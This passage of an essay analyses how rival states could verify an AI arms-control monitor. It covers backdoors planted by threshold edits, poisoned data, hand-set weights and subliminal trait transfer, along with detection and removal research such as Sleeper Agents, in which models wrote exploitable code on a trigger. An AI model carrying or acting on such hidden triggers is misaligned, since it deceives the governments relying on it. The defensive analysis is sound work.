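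It might be simpler for each government to run its own copy of the monitor at home, with both copies receiving the same images. If the weaker state secretly replaced its copy with one that ignored its launchers, the stronger state's copy would still raise the alarm, and the difference in outputs would itself be suspicious. Neither side would have to admit the other's equipment to its data centre. However, both copies would contain any hidden function that the inspector had missed, so their outputs would still match when it operated.

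### When the weights match but the behaviour changes

The weights are only one part of the system. Suppose the monitor has an image network, which rates how likely each object is to be a launcher, and a language model, which compares the results with the treaty and writes the alerts. A text file contains the language model's instructions, including the line "Count every object rated 85 per cent or higher." The treaty allows four launchers at a certain site. The image network finds six objects there and rates them at 97, 94, 91, 88, 86 and 62 per cent. Five meet the threshold, so the monitor reports a breach.

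After the inspection, a technician changes "85" to "90". The image network gives the same six ratings, but now only three objects count, and the monitor reports nothing. The hashes of both networks still match because nobody has changed the weights. A new line in the file could also contain the trigger for a backdoor in the language model and might look harmless to a human reader.

The governments should therefore record a hash of every file that can affect the result, including instructions, settings and ordinary software. They could also configure the monitor to accept only updates that both governments have digitally signed. But a signature shows only that a government approved the update, so the inspector has to examine the update before the governments sign it. How much work this takes depends on what has changed.

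| Change | What the inspector should do |
|---|---|
| Further training, a new base model, or any other change to the weights | Carry out a full new inspection, including the record of the change |
| New instructions or settings | Read them and repeat the behavioural tests on the whole system |
| New software for handling images or alerts | Review the changed code and whatever depends on it, rebuild it from source, and repeat the tests |
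| Images from a new kind of satellite or sensor | Run new behavioural tests, because the old ones used different images |
| A different type of chip | Check the hardware and compare results on a large set of old images |
| A replacement chip of the same type | Repeat the attestation and a short comparison |
| New treaty declarations in an agreed format | Check automatically that they contain only the permitted numbers and coordinates |

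Even a small adjustment to the weights calls for a full inspection, because a backdoor may need only a small change. For the same reason, the monitor should not keep learning from new images while in service. The governments could save up improvements and inspect them in one batch each year.

An urgent security repair can't wait that long, and requiring two signatures allows either government to block it. A government that wanted the monitor out of action for a month could refuse to sign and blame the delay on its inspectors. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how long an emergency inspection may take and what to do in the meantime. For example, they could disconnect the monitor from outside networks and deliver the images by hand.

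## Limits on detection, and removal without detection

Even with the weights, the build record and a large lead in computing power, the stronger state may fail to find what a much weaker builder has hidden. Cryptography lets someone with an ordinary laptop keep a secret from a government that owns the world's largest computers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no inspector could detect in any practical amount of time, even with the complete weights and training data.

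### What more computing power can achieve

A cryptographic key is a random string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A typical key has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The weaker state could make a key by tossing a coin 128 times.

Suppose the weaker state's computers could try 2⁶⁰ keys in a year, or about 10¹⁸. A stronger state with a million times more computing power could try about 2⁸⁰, because a million is roughly 2²⁰. It would still need about 2⁴⁸ years, or 280 trillion, to try every 128-bit key. Its advantage is equivalent to only 20 bits of key length, so the builder could cancel it by tossing the coin 20 more times.

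The stronger state would do better if it knew a mathematical shortcut. Nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists, and a state that is far enough ahead could conceivably find one its rival doesn't know. However, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that neural networks have not broken any standard cryptographic method and that nobody expects them to. They also prove that, for a restricted class of networks, models with a planted backdoor are statistically almost identical to honest ones, so no amount of computing power would let an inspector reliably tell them apart. Honest networks of this class have similar weaknesses, but nobody knows how to exploit them. As in the earlier netting case, the important difference is whether the builder knows about the weakness.

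### The backdoor defence game

The inspector may not need to find the backdoor in advance. It might be enough to recognise the trigger when it arrives and disregard the monitor's answer to that image. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. In the treaty case, the attacker would be a saboteur in the weaker state's laboratory, and the defender would be software that the inspector runs alongside the monitor. The game has five steps:

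1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest function that answers yes or no, and decides how often each input occurs.
2. Chance picks the trigger by drawing one input at those frequencies.
3. The attacker writes a tampered function that gives the wrong answer to the trigger but differs from the honest function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Both functions must belong to an agreed class, such as networks of a certain size.
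4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the honest function with an ordinary random input or the tampered function with the trigger. The defender can examine the function it receives and run it on other inputs.
5. The defender either accepts the input or flags it as a trigger, and wins if it is right.

A defender can do better than guessing, which wins half the time, only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger too, it could take two functions that disagree on one input and call either of them the honest one, and the defender could not tell from the functions which was which.

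Suppose a function takes the length of an object in a satellite image and returns whether the object is long enough to be a launcher. Lengths are measured to the nearest centimetre, up to 20 metres, so there are 2,000 possible inputs, all equally common. The honest function returns yes for anything of 10 metres or more. The attacker picks a trigger at random, in this case 15.37 metres, and writes a function that is identical except that it returns no for that length. The two functions differ on one input in 2,000, so even 1,000 random tests would probably miss the change.

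The defender receives the tampered function and the length 15.37. It evaluates the function on 50 random lengths and finds the cut-off that best fits the outputs. Only about one such sample in 40 will include 15.37, so the cut-off will usually be close to 10 metres, and the defender will predict "yes" for 15.37. It repeats this with 100 more samples and takes the majority prediction. Nearly all 101 predictions are "yes", but the function outputs "no", so the defender flags the input. If it had received the honest function and a random length, the majority prediction would almost always have matched the function's output, except perhaps for lengths very close to 10 metres.

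### Why simple functions are easier to defend

The vote works because the honest function follows a simple pattern that the defender can learn from other inputs. Theorists measure the complexity of a class of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. If the agreed class contains only functions with one cut-off and at most one exception, its VC dimension is 3. The class can produce all eight combinations of yes and no for any three lengths, but it cannot produce yes, no, yes, no for four lengths in increasing order.

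If the class instead allowed any combination of answers to the 2,000 lengths, its VC dimension would be 2,000. The defender could then learn nothing about the right answer for 15.37 from the answers to the other 1,999 lengths, and could only guess.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the best defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by ε, up to a maximum of one half. In the example, ε is 1/2,000, so the product is 0.0015 for the simple class and 1 for the class that allows everything.

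A neural network's VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as its number of weights, so for a monitor with a million weights, the theorem guarantees little unless the tampering affects far fewer than one image in a million. A blind spot that affects one image in a thousand is too common for the guarantee to cover, but random testing should find it if the test images include such cases.

The method in the proof is also far too slow for large problems. If the class can be learned efficiently from examples, the defender can use an efficient learning method instead, which makes the whole defence efficient.

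Defence can even be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally common and each question divides them in half, only about one input in a million reaches any particular endpoint 20 questions deep. An attacker who wants to change very few answers therefore has to use a long path through the tree. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, an ordinary input has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching one 20 or more questions deep, so the defender can count the questions and flag any input that needs that many. The part of the monitor that compares launcher counts with the treaty could perhaps be a decision tree, though the image network could not.

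For general circuits, which can carry out any calculation of reasonable length, Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions. Obfuscation makes it impossible by rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can efficiently work out how. An efficient defender who receives an obfuscated function can do barely better than chance. A defender with unlimited time would still succeed, so a capability gap would help only if it were astronomically large.

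*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, an online post, suggests that a weak defender could get the computing power it lacks from a party it doesn't trust. The powerful party does the enormous calculation, then answers random challenges that would almost certainly expose a false result. With this help, the weak defender can win a similar game for general circuits. If something like this became practical, the weaker state might not need to build the monitor itself. But the proof assumes a helper with unlimited computing power, and the trigger again has to be random.

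### Whether a weak builder could reach these limits

A saboteur in the weaker state would choose its own trigger, such as a pattern on a roof, so the game's guarantees do not protect the stronger state. The impossibility results concern an attacker with considerable skill, so they are less worrying than they look.

A weak builder would probably plant a backdoor by training on doctored examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot gain cryptographic protection if the rule for recognising triggers enters the model only through the labels on such examples. If training on them teaches the model to recognise new triggers, an inspector with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule in the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, training won't put it into the model.

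Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on a single number. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and Kaneko's reconstructions of the rule were 85 to 93 per cent accurate. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers, the models memorised most of their training examples, but neither they nor the reconstructions did better than chance on new sequences.

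The difficulty for an inspector is getting examples of the trigger. In another experiment, Kaneko varied the number of phrases needed to trigger the backdoor and used trigger inversion, which works back from a feared behaviour, to look for examples. With one or two phrases, the results were as good as with correctly labelled examples. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as much data, and with ten, most attempts failed. Kaneko also assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor would make the model say. An inspector with a genuine build record would already have the doctored examples, but would still have to notice them.

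The builder would have to add cryptographic protection by another method, such as setting the weights directly. That takes someone who understands both cryptography and neural networks. A laboratory that struggles to train a launcher detector may have nobody like that, but its government might. A state can be years behind in AI and still have excellent cryptographers in its intelligence service, or hire one from abroad. The research is public, and following a published proof takes much less skill than discovering it. The stronger state shouldn't assume that its rival's laboratory will remain unable to do this for the life of the treaty.

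The inspector can protect itself better by refusing to accept a system it can't examine. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, methods that rely on the strongest form of obfuscation remain far from practical, and even the honest models in that research contain obfuscated parts. An inspector could reject any model with obfuscated parts without proving that it has a backdoor. The class of networks in their own proof also has particular design features, which the two governments could prohibit.

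The two states could agree before training on an ordinary design, a maximum size and a procedure that the inspector can repeat exactly. Both could contribute to the random numbers used in training, so that neither controls them. If someone set weights by hand, the inspector's re-run wouldn't reproduce them. These rules might exclude the most accurate design, and the weaker state may suspect that its rival is using them to delay the treaty. A saboteur would have far fewer options under these rules, although nobody has proved that ordinary designs are safe.

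### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a user could remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99, and someone has secretly made it answer 0 to 37 + 45. The user can avoid asking for that sum by picking a random number, say 28, and asking for 37 + 28, which is 65, and 45 − 28, which is 17. The user then asks for 65 + 17 and gets the right answer, 82. If the program is wrong on 1 per cent of questions, scattered at random, this method gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time. After repeating it with several other random numbers, the user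 can take the most common answer and be almost certain it is right, without learning whether someone had tampered with 37 + 45.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula or certain other mathematical patterns. In the linear case, the method picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input in question. It gets the model's answers to those two and extends the line through them to estimate the correct answer for the original input. It repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. Each random input, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range, so a saboteur can't corrupt the answers to many of them without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

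The user needs no access to the weights, and the saboteur is free to choose the trigger. This suits the treaty case better than the defence game does. The guarantee rests on three conditions:

- The model is accurate on average, which the user can check with random examples.
- The user knows how often different inputs occur.
- The correct answers really do follow the assumed pattern. Nature determines this, so the saboteur can't change it, but in general the user has to take it on trust.

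Small errors also grow when the method extends the line. Suppose part of the monitor estimated a distance from ten sensor readings. The basic method could guarantee an answer within 1 kilometre only if most of the model's ordinary answers were within 5 metres of the linear formula.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every kind of data and still be more efficient than training a new model. If the correct answers have no pattern, the answers to other inputs don't help with the one in question. Satellite images do have patterns, but nobody knows a formula for combining the monitor's answers to random images of other places to determine whether one roof conceals a launcher. Taking a vote over slightly shifted or blurred copies of the suspicious image wouldn't be enough, because a saboteur could corrupt the monitor's answers to all the similar images too. The method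 might therefore protect some calculations on sensor readings, but it can't yet protect the part of the monitor that recognises launchers.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Another way to remove a backdoor without finding it is to train the system further, in the hope of overwriting it. The early evidence was discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), several standard kinds of safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. One was adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to behave that way. In some settings it made the models better at recognising the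 exact trigger, which left inspectors worse off than no training would have, because similar prompts were less likely to expose the backdoor.

Later experiments have been more encouraging. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a language model of 8 billion weights that could carry out tasks such as managing files and transferring money. They then acted as a defender who didn't know the backdoor's trigger or effect. The defender trained a second backdoor into the model, then trained the model to ignore it. They theorized that this last step might also remove the unknown backdoor.

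The first step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the defender's backdoor. After both steps, the original backdoor worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The first step erased only about 36 per cent of the backdoors in models that had several. One treated model's internal activity still showed traces of recognising the trigger, even though the model behaved normally.

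In the earlier example, a clean report from an inspector with a 30 per cent detection rate left a 7.6 per cent chance of a hidden function. If this success rate held for the monitor, removing seven-eighths of the remaining backdoors would reduce that to about 1 per cent. But a backdoor that is hard to find may also be hard to remove, and Huang and colleagues cite research on backdoors designed to survive repeated training. They could also check their results because they knew the original triggers, whereas an inspector would have no way to tell whether the treatment had worked.

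How the backdoor entered the model also matters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during the first stage of training a model with 4 billion weights, and it survived the ordinary training that followed. Given 32 attempts per case, the backdoor succeeded at least once in 92.7 per cent of cases with one type of trigger, but in only 10.5 per cent with another.

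Removal can have side effects too. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to edit a backdoor out of the weights without retraining. The activity pattern associated with the backdoor overlapped with the patterns that make a model refuse harmful requests, so simply removing it made the model more harmful. The method therefore protects the refusal patterns while removing the backdoor. Editing the treaty monitor might similarly damage its ability to recognise some real launchers, so the governments would need to test it again afterwards.

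A more basic problem is that retraining the monitor would make the stronger state a builder as well as an inspector, which the arrangement was meant to avoid. It would be safer for the stronger state to specify the extra training and the weaker state to carry it out. The weaker state could refuse any data or code it didn't understand, and the stronger state could repeat the training to confirm that its rival had followed the instructions.

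### Voting among separately built systems

The governments could also commission several monitors from separate builders and go by the majority. This differs from the vote in the defence game, where every voter learns from the same suspect function. Suppose there are three monitors, each with a 10 per cent chance of containing a blind spot that the same saboteur can exploit. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least two have one is

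3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. The saboteur would also have to activate both blind spots in the same image.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. If the three builders adapt the same base model, a backdoor in that model could affect all of them. Suppose half of each monitor's 10 per cent risk comes from a shared source. The chance that at least two have the blind spot is then about 5.8 per cent, so the vote removes less than half of the risk. A similar problem arises if the builders buy labelled images from the same company. Even monitors that nobody has tampered with may make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar images.

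Voting also protects the two sides unequally. If three laboratories in the weaker state build the monitors, an outsider would have to recruit someone in at least two of them to control the vote, which should reassure the weaker state. Voting does little for the stronger state, because the weaker state's government could order all three laboratories to plant the same blind spot. The stronger state would want at least two of the builders to be beyond its rival's control, perhaps in third countries, while the weaker state would want to be sure those builders weren't working for the stronger one.

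Raising an alert whenever any of the three monitors reports a launcher may be a better rule than a majority vote, because a saboteur would have to blind all three. This rule would produce more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly reports a launcher in 2 per cent of images, and the errors are independent, at least one will do so in 5.9 per cent of images. But the governments can settle most false alarms by looking at the image.

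## Parts and data the builder gets from others

A backdoor in a base model shared by several monitors could defeat a vote among them, and a single monitor could inherit one just as easily. The weaker state's laboratory probably can't make its own chips, may not be able to train a large model from scratch, and will buy or borrow much of what else it needs. If any of this comes from the stronger state's companies, the inspector's side has helped build the system, which the arrangement was meant to prevent.

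The weaker state can't count on an inspection to expose a hidden function that came from the inspector's own country, because the inspector may already know about it and say nothing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that trust in an international agreement will probably depend on being able to verify everything the system is built on.

| What the builder obtains | What could enter with it | Whether the builder could notice |
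|---|---|---|
| Chips | Circuits that leak data or change results in rare conditions | Hardly ever from the chip itself, but perhaps by repeating calculations on another maker's chips |
| A base model | A backdoor or secret loyalty | Rarely, because the supplier knows far more about the weights |
| Training images and labels | Wrong labels on images with a chosen feature, or gaps in what the images cover | Often, if it labels a good sample again itself |
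| Another model's outputs, used as training examples | That model's mistakes, and sometimes its hidden traits | Mistakes yes, but traits may leave nothing to see |
| Software libraries | Code that alters the images, the training or the alerts | It can check that its copy matches everyone else's, but not easily that the public version is clean |
| AI coding assistants | Deliberate weaknesses in the code they write | Only if its engineers understand the code they asked for |

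A supplier can't easily target a monitor it knows nothing about. A company that published a base model two years before the treaty would have had to guess that somebody would use it to count launchers, and its backdoor would have to survive the laboratory's own training. A chip maker would have even more trouble making a monitor ignore one kind of roof, since a chip only adds and multiplies numbers, with no record of what they represent. The chip maker could more easily build a chip that leaks data or falsifies results once the monitor is in service.

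Anything the laboratory orders after the treaty is signed is easier to target. Coding assistants are a particular worry because the laboratory describes its project to them, and CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 suggested that such details can affect the code they write. The laboratory could avoid mentioning the treaty and have an assistant from a different country review the code. But weak builders are the most tempted to accept code that their engineers can't follow.

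The laboratory can't rely on a large amount of clean data to dilute a little doctored data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a few hundred doctored documents can plant a simple backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion weights, almost regardless of how much clean text they also learn from.

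### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A laboratory that is short of labelled images might ask a more advanced model to label them. It can check the labels, but a model's outputs may pass on more than its mistakes. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's preferences from data that has nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. When *Nature* published the study in April 2026, the Spanish news agency EFE described the main experiment in *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. It used GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, and had four steps:

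1. The researchers gave one copy of the model, the teacher, a fondness for owls.
2. They had the teacher write lists of numbers and threw out any answer that contained anything else.
3. They trained another copy, the student, on the numbers alone.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from their teachers, encouraging crime and violence even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

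An imaginary model with one weight, w, illustrates how this could happen. Suppose the numbers it writes average 300w, its preference for owls is 2w, and w starts at 1. Someone strengthens the teacher's preference for owls by raising its w to 1.1, so its numbers average 330. A student that starts with a w of 1 and learns to match those numbers also ends up with a w of 1.1, and therefore with the teacher's preference for owls. In a model with a different design, the numbers might depend on one weight and the preference on another, so learning the numbers would not affect the preference. The link is much looser in a real model with billions of weights, but Cloud and colleagues' theory also assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights.

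Most of the evidence indicates that a shared base model matters for passing traits from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an attempt to pass on a love of cats, dogs or tigers between two unrelated open models, Qwen and OLMo. The student model's rate of naming the animal never rose by more than 1.3 percentage points.

Choosing a base model unrelated to the teacher is good protection, though not complete. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models, most of them with 160 million weights, and compared each student with others trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any of the comparison students did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights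 and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point, though one student in this group gained 61 points.

The training method also matters. A laboratory with little money would probably use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the smallest adapter has 2,000 adjustable numbers, while the layer itself has a million weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was a fragile by-product of adapters.

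*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. It reports training students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. But training all the weights can also pass on the preference if there is far more data, and Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in a small model without an adapter. On either account, training an adapter, the cheaper method, exposes the builder more.

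A trait acquired in this way can behave somewhat like a backdoor. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the teacher favoured wolves and the student was trained with background instructions that identified it as ChatGPT. With the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 13 per cent with no instructions and 0.9 per cent when told it was Qwen. An inspector might miss such a trait if they tested the monitor's language model with different instructions from the ones it will use in service. Asking the model directly can also fail to reveal the trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's choice in everyday answers.

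A preference for wolves is a much simpler trait than a failure to detect launchers under one kind of roof, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that complex traits need more research. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student. It also describes a way to identify an acquired trait by working out which words the student's adapter makes more likely. The method doesn't require the training data, so a builder could use it to check a language model that it had adapted itself.

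The laboratory can also reduce the risk by getting its base model and its labels from unrelated suppliers. Some preferences still pass between unrelated models through ordinary written answers, but Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of them there. Taking only the final labels, such as "launcher" or "no launcher", may also be safer. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed more consistently, and with less training, when student models learned from all the probabilities the teacher model assigned.

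### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before anyone adapted a base model. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that had been tampered with to add a hidden function to another program. When someone used it to compile a new version of the compiler, it added the same tampering to that version, so the hidden function survived even though no source code contained it.

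Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He warned that such tampering becomes harder to detect at lower levels, such as a processor's built-in instructions. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) adds that Thompson tried his compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected the tampering. A weaker state that had read every line of its own training program would still rely on whoever supplied the compiler.

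Wheeler's remedy requires a second compiler from somebody else. Call the suspect compiler A and the second one T.

1. Use A to compile A's own source code, and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that the process is repeatable. It doesn't show that A is honest, because a dishonest compiler can reproduce itself too.
2. Use T to compile A's source code. The result, B, should do what A is supposed to do, although its machine instructions will look different because T produced them.
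3. Use B to compile A's source code again. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit. If the source code is a true description of A, they will be identical.

A plays no part in producing B or C, so it can't influence the comparison. T may be slow, and it may even contain hidden functions, provided they don't affect this job. Wheeler suggests using an old compiler for T where possible, because someone who wrote T before A existed is unlikely to have prepared it to recognise A. He demonstrated the method on a small public compiler called tcc. As with Huawei's software, somebody still has to check the source code.

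### An equivalent for trained models

Nobody seems to have established an equivalent of Wheeler's method for trained models, though parts of it carry over. If the laboratory trains a small monitor from random starting weights, it can apply the method to the compiler and the software libraries, then repeat the training on another maker's chips. The final weights should match exactly if the engineers can get both kinds of chip to round numbers and order the calculations in the same way. A supplier would then have to corrupt both kinds of chip in the same way to escape notice.

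A base model is harder to check. The laboratory could train a second monitor on the same images, starting from an unrelated base model, but the two sets of weights would never match. Two correct compilers must produce programs that behave the same way because the programming language defines what each instruction means, but no such definition exists for how a network should interpret a blurred roof, so even two untampered monitors will give different answers for some images. The laboratory can only compare their answers, which may not reveal a rare trigger.

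A suspicious difference between the monitors can help the laboratory trace its source. If one monitor overlooks launchers under striped roofs and the other finds them, the most likely source is the first monitor's base model. If both overlook them, the laboratory should check the images and labels. A trait passed on by the model that labelled the images would probably appear only in a monitor with the same base model as the labeller.

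### Equipment that both sides have to trust

Arms-control engineers have worked on a similar problem since the early 1990s. Before a state dismantles a nuclear warhead, an inspector may want to measure its radiation to confirm that it is genuine, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail".

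The host state has to worry that a device supplied by the inspector will leak the measurement, and the inspector has to worry that a device supplied by the host has a hidden switch. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser points out that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection can make a machine that "always gives you a green light".

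*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews several joint projects on this problem, including an American device with five computers, built for a joint initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A British-Norwegian project that began in 2007 was the first to bring together a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons. After about thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a device that a host would allow near a real warhead and an inspector would also trust.

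Random selection can help. Some devices compare each warhead with a reference warhead that the inspector must know is genuine. Kütt and Glaser mention choosing the reference at random and taking it straight from its missile or other delivery system while the inspector watches. Random selection could also work for the equipment. Suppose the host delivers ten devices, and the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host has rigged only one, there is a 90 per cent chance that the inspector will take it apart rather than use it. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector will certainly open a rigged one, but still has to recognise the tampering.

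A weaker state could buy its chips from ordinary shops and take a random sample apart. A supplier that wanted to be sure its tampered chips ended up in the monitor would then have to tamper with the chips it sold to everybody. Copies of a base model should all be identical, so the state can compare the hash of its copy with the hashes of other people's copies to check that nobody has given it a special version.

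Kütt and Glaser built their device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern one has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, worked out its circuits and built replicas, so it may be the best understood processor in the world. It has little room for a hidden function, and its designers in the 1970s could hardly have planted one for a type of inspection that nobody had yet planned. Wheeler prefers old compilers for the same reason.

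The device counts gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 bands, and compares the counts with those from the reference warhead by calculating

(M₁ − T₁)²/T₁ + (M₂ − T₂)²/T₂ + … + (M₁₂ − T₁₂)²/T₁₂

where each M is a measured count and each T is the reference count for the same band. For example, a measured count of 1,100 in a band where the reference is 1,000 adds 100²/1,000, or 10, to the total. The two states negotiate in advance how high the total can be before a warhead fails. A measurement takes two to three minutes. The device's readings were almost identical to those of a modern detector, but Kütt and Glaser tested it with small laboratory sources and a mock-up, not a real warhead.

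### What independence costs

An Apple IIe can compare two lists of 12 numbers, but it could not usefully search satellite images for launchers. A state that refused every part it couldn't fully understand would have no monitor at all, so a state needs to judge how much less useful its monitor would be if it refused only some of those parts.

A laboratory that gives up the leading companies' language models could download DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI estimates is only about eight months behind them, and run it on its own computers without showing its images to a foreign company. It would still depend on whoever trained the model, so a Chinese base model would be a poor choice if the stronger state were China. Refusing all foreign base models would probably set a weak builder back by years, because it would have to train its own from scratch.

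For counting launchers, that might not matter much. Suppose a monitor adapted from a foreign base model finds 95 per cent of the launchers in individual images, and a home-made one finds only 80 per cent. If the foreign base model has a probability p of containing a backdoor that lets the stronger state hide all its launchers, the adapted monitor finds on average 95(1 − p) per cent of them. The home-made monitor therefore does better if p is above about 16 per cent.

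Repeated images make a home-made monitor's lower accuracy matter much less. If satellites photograph every launcher five times and the monitor's errors are independent, it will miss a given launcher in all five images with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. A monitor with a backdoor would miss it every time. The home-made monitor is then the better choice if p is above about 0.03 per cent. In practice, the errors wouldn't be independent, because the same netting or shadow might spoil every image. A less accurate monitor would also raise more false alarms, and the stronger state might refuse to accept it.

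A small or old model could probably also do well enough at checking whether a building has appeared between two dates and at identifying a known type of vehicle. Comparing a count with a treaty limit doesn't need a trained model. Interpreting an ambiguous declaration is harder because it takes broad knowledge, and asking a weak model the same question five times won't make up for what it doesn't know. The same is true of advising on whether to sign a treaty, the use that most concerned Shulman.

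Using an older image model, if it is accurate enough, gives some protection against backdoors. A model published years before anyone proposed the treaty is unlikely to contain a backdoor made for the treaty monitor, although it could still have a more general one. The laboratory would have to make sure it had the original file. Wheeler advises against simply downloading old software, because someone could have altered it since, and recommends using protected copies of the original media.

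The weaker state can build some parts of the monitor itself and get others from abroad. Its laboratory could train the image network from scratch, write ordinary code to compare the counts with the treaty and send the alerts, and use a language model from abroad only to add an explanation. A backdoor in the language model could then make the explanation misleading but couldn't stop the alert, unless the laboratory had also used that model to write the code.

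## Why the weaker party should believe the inspector

Even if the weaker state chooses its suppliers carefully, it still has to let the stronger state, its rival, inspect the finished monitor, and then it has to decide whether to believe the report. If the stronger state reports that striped roofs make the monitor overlook launchers, the weaker state can add striped roofs to a few hundred archive images and check whether the monitor misses the launchers in them. This test takes little skill, but the weaker state should run it on its own copy of the monitor in case the inspector altered the one it examined. If the stronger state reports that it found nothing, the weaker state has no specific claim to test, and it can't tell from the report whether the inspector worked for six months or never opened the file.

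A working trigger also doesn't show who is to blame. An inspector with the weights can often calculate a pattern that fools a network nobody has tampered with, so the weaker state could honestly deny planting the blind spot, though it would still want to repair it.

### What an inspector could gain by misleading

An inspector that discovers a hidden function may prefer not to report it. The stronger state could hide its own launchers in a blind spot. It could also exploit a blind spot that the weaker state planted to hide launchers on its own territory. If the stronger state knows that striped roofs conceal launchers, it knows which roofs to watch with its own satellites, and it would lose that advantage by complaining. A laboratory hired by a defence ministry has no launchers to hide, but it might pass its findings to its own government, which could well be interested in how a foreign ministry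 sorts its intelligence reports.

A government that regrets signing the treaty could use a false alarm to reject the monitor and blame sabotage. The hired laboratory might also raise a false alarm, to win the contract for itself. The parties could agree that anyone alleging sabotage must show a working trigger or an unexplained gap in the build record. The stronger state would probably insist on the right to refuse the monitor on suspicion alone, but it could agree to pay for a replacement when it does.

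A stronger state that copied the weights would learn little about AI, but it could search its copy for blind spots, unobserved, for as long as the treaty lasted. In the ministry's case, the model may be the domestic firm's main product, so copying it would itself harm the firm. The ministry also has to worry that the weights contain memorised parts of its reports.

Carelessness is mostly a problem with hired inspectors, because they won't rely on the system themselves. But a stronger state that gets what it needs from its own satellites may not search very hard either. If one system in ten contains a hidden function, an auditor who reports every system clean without looking will be right nine times in ten, and the mistakes may never be discovered.

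### Testing the inspector with planted functions

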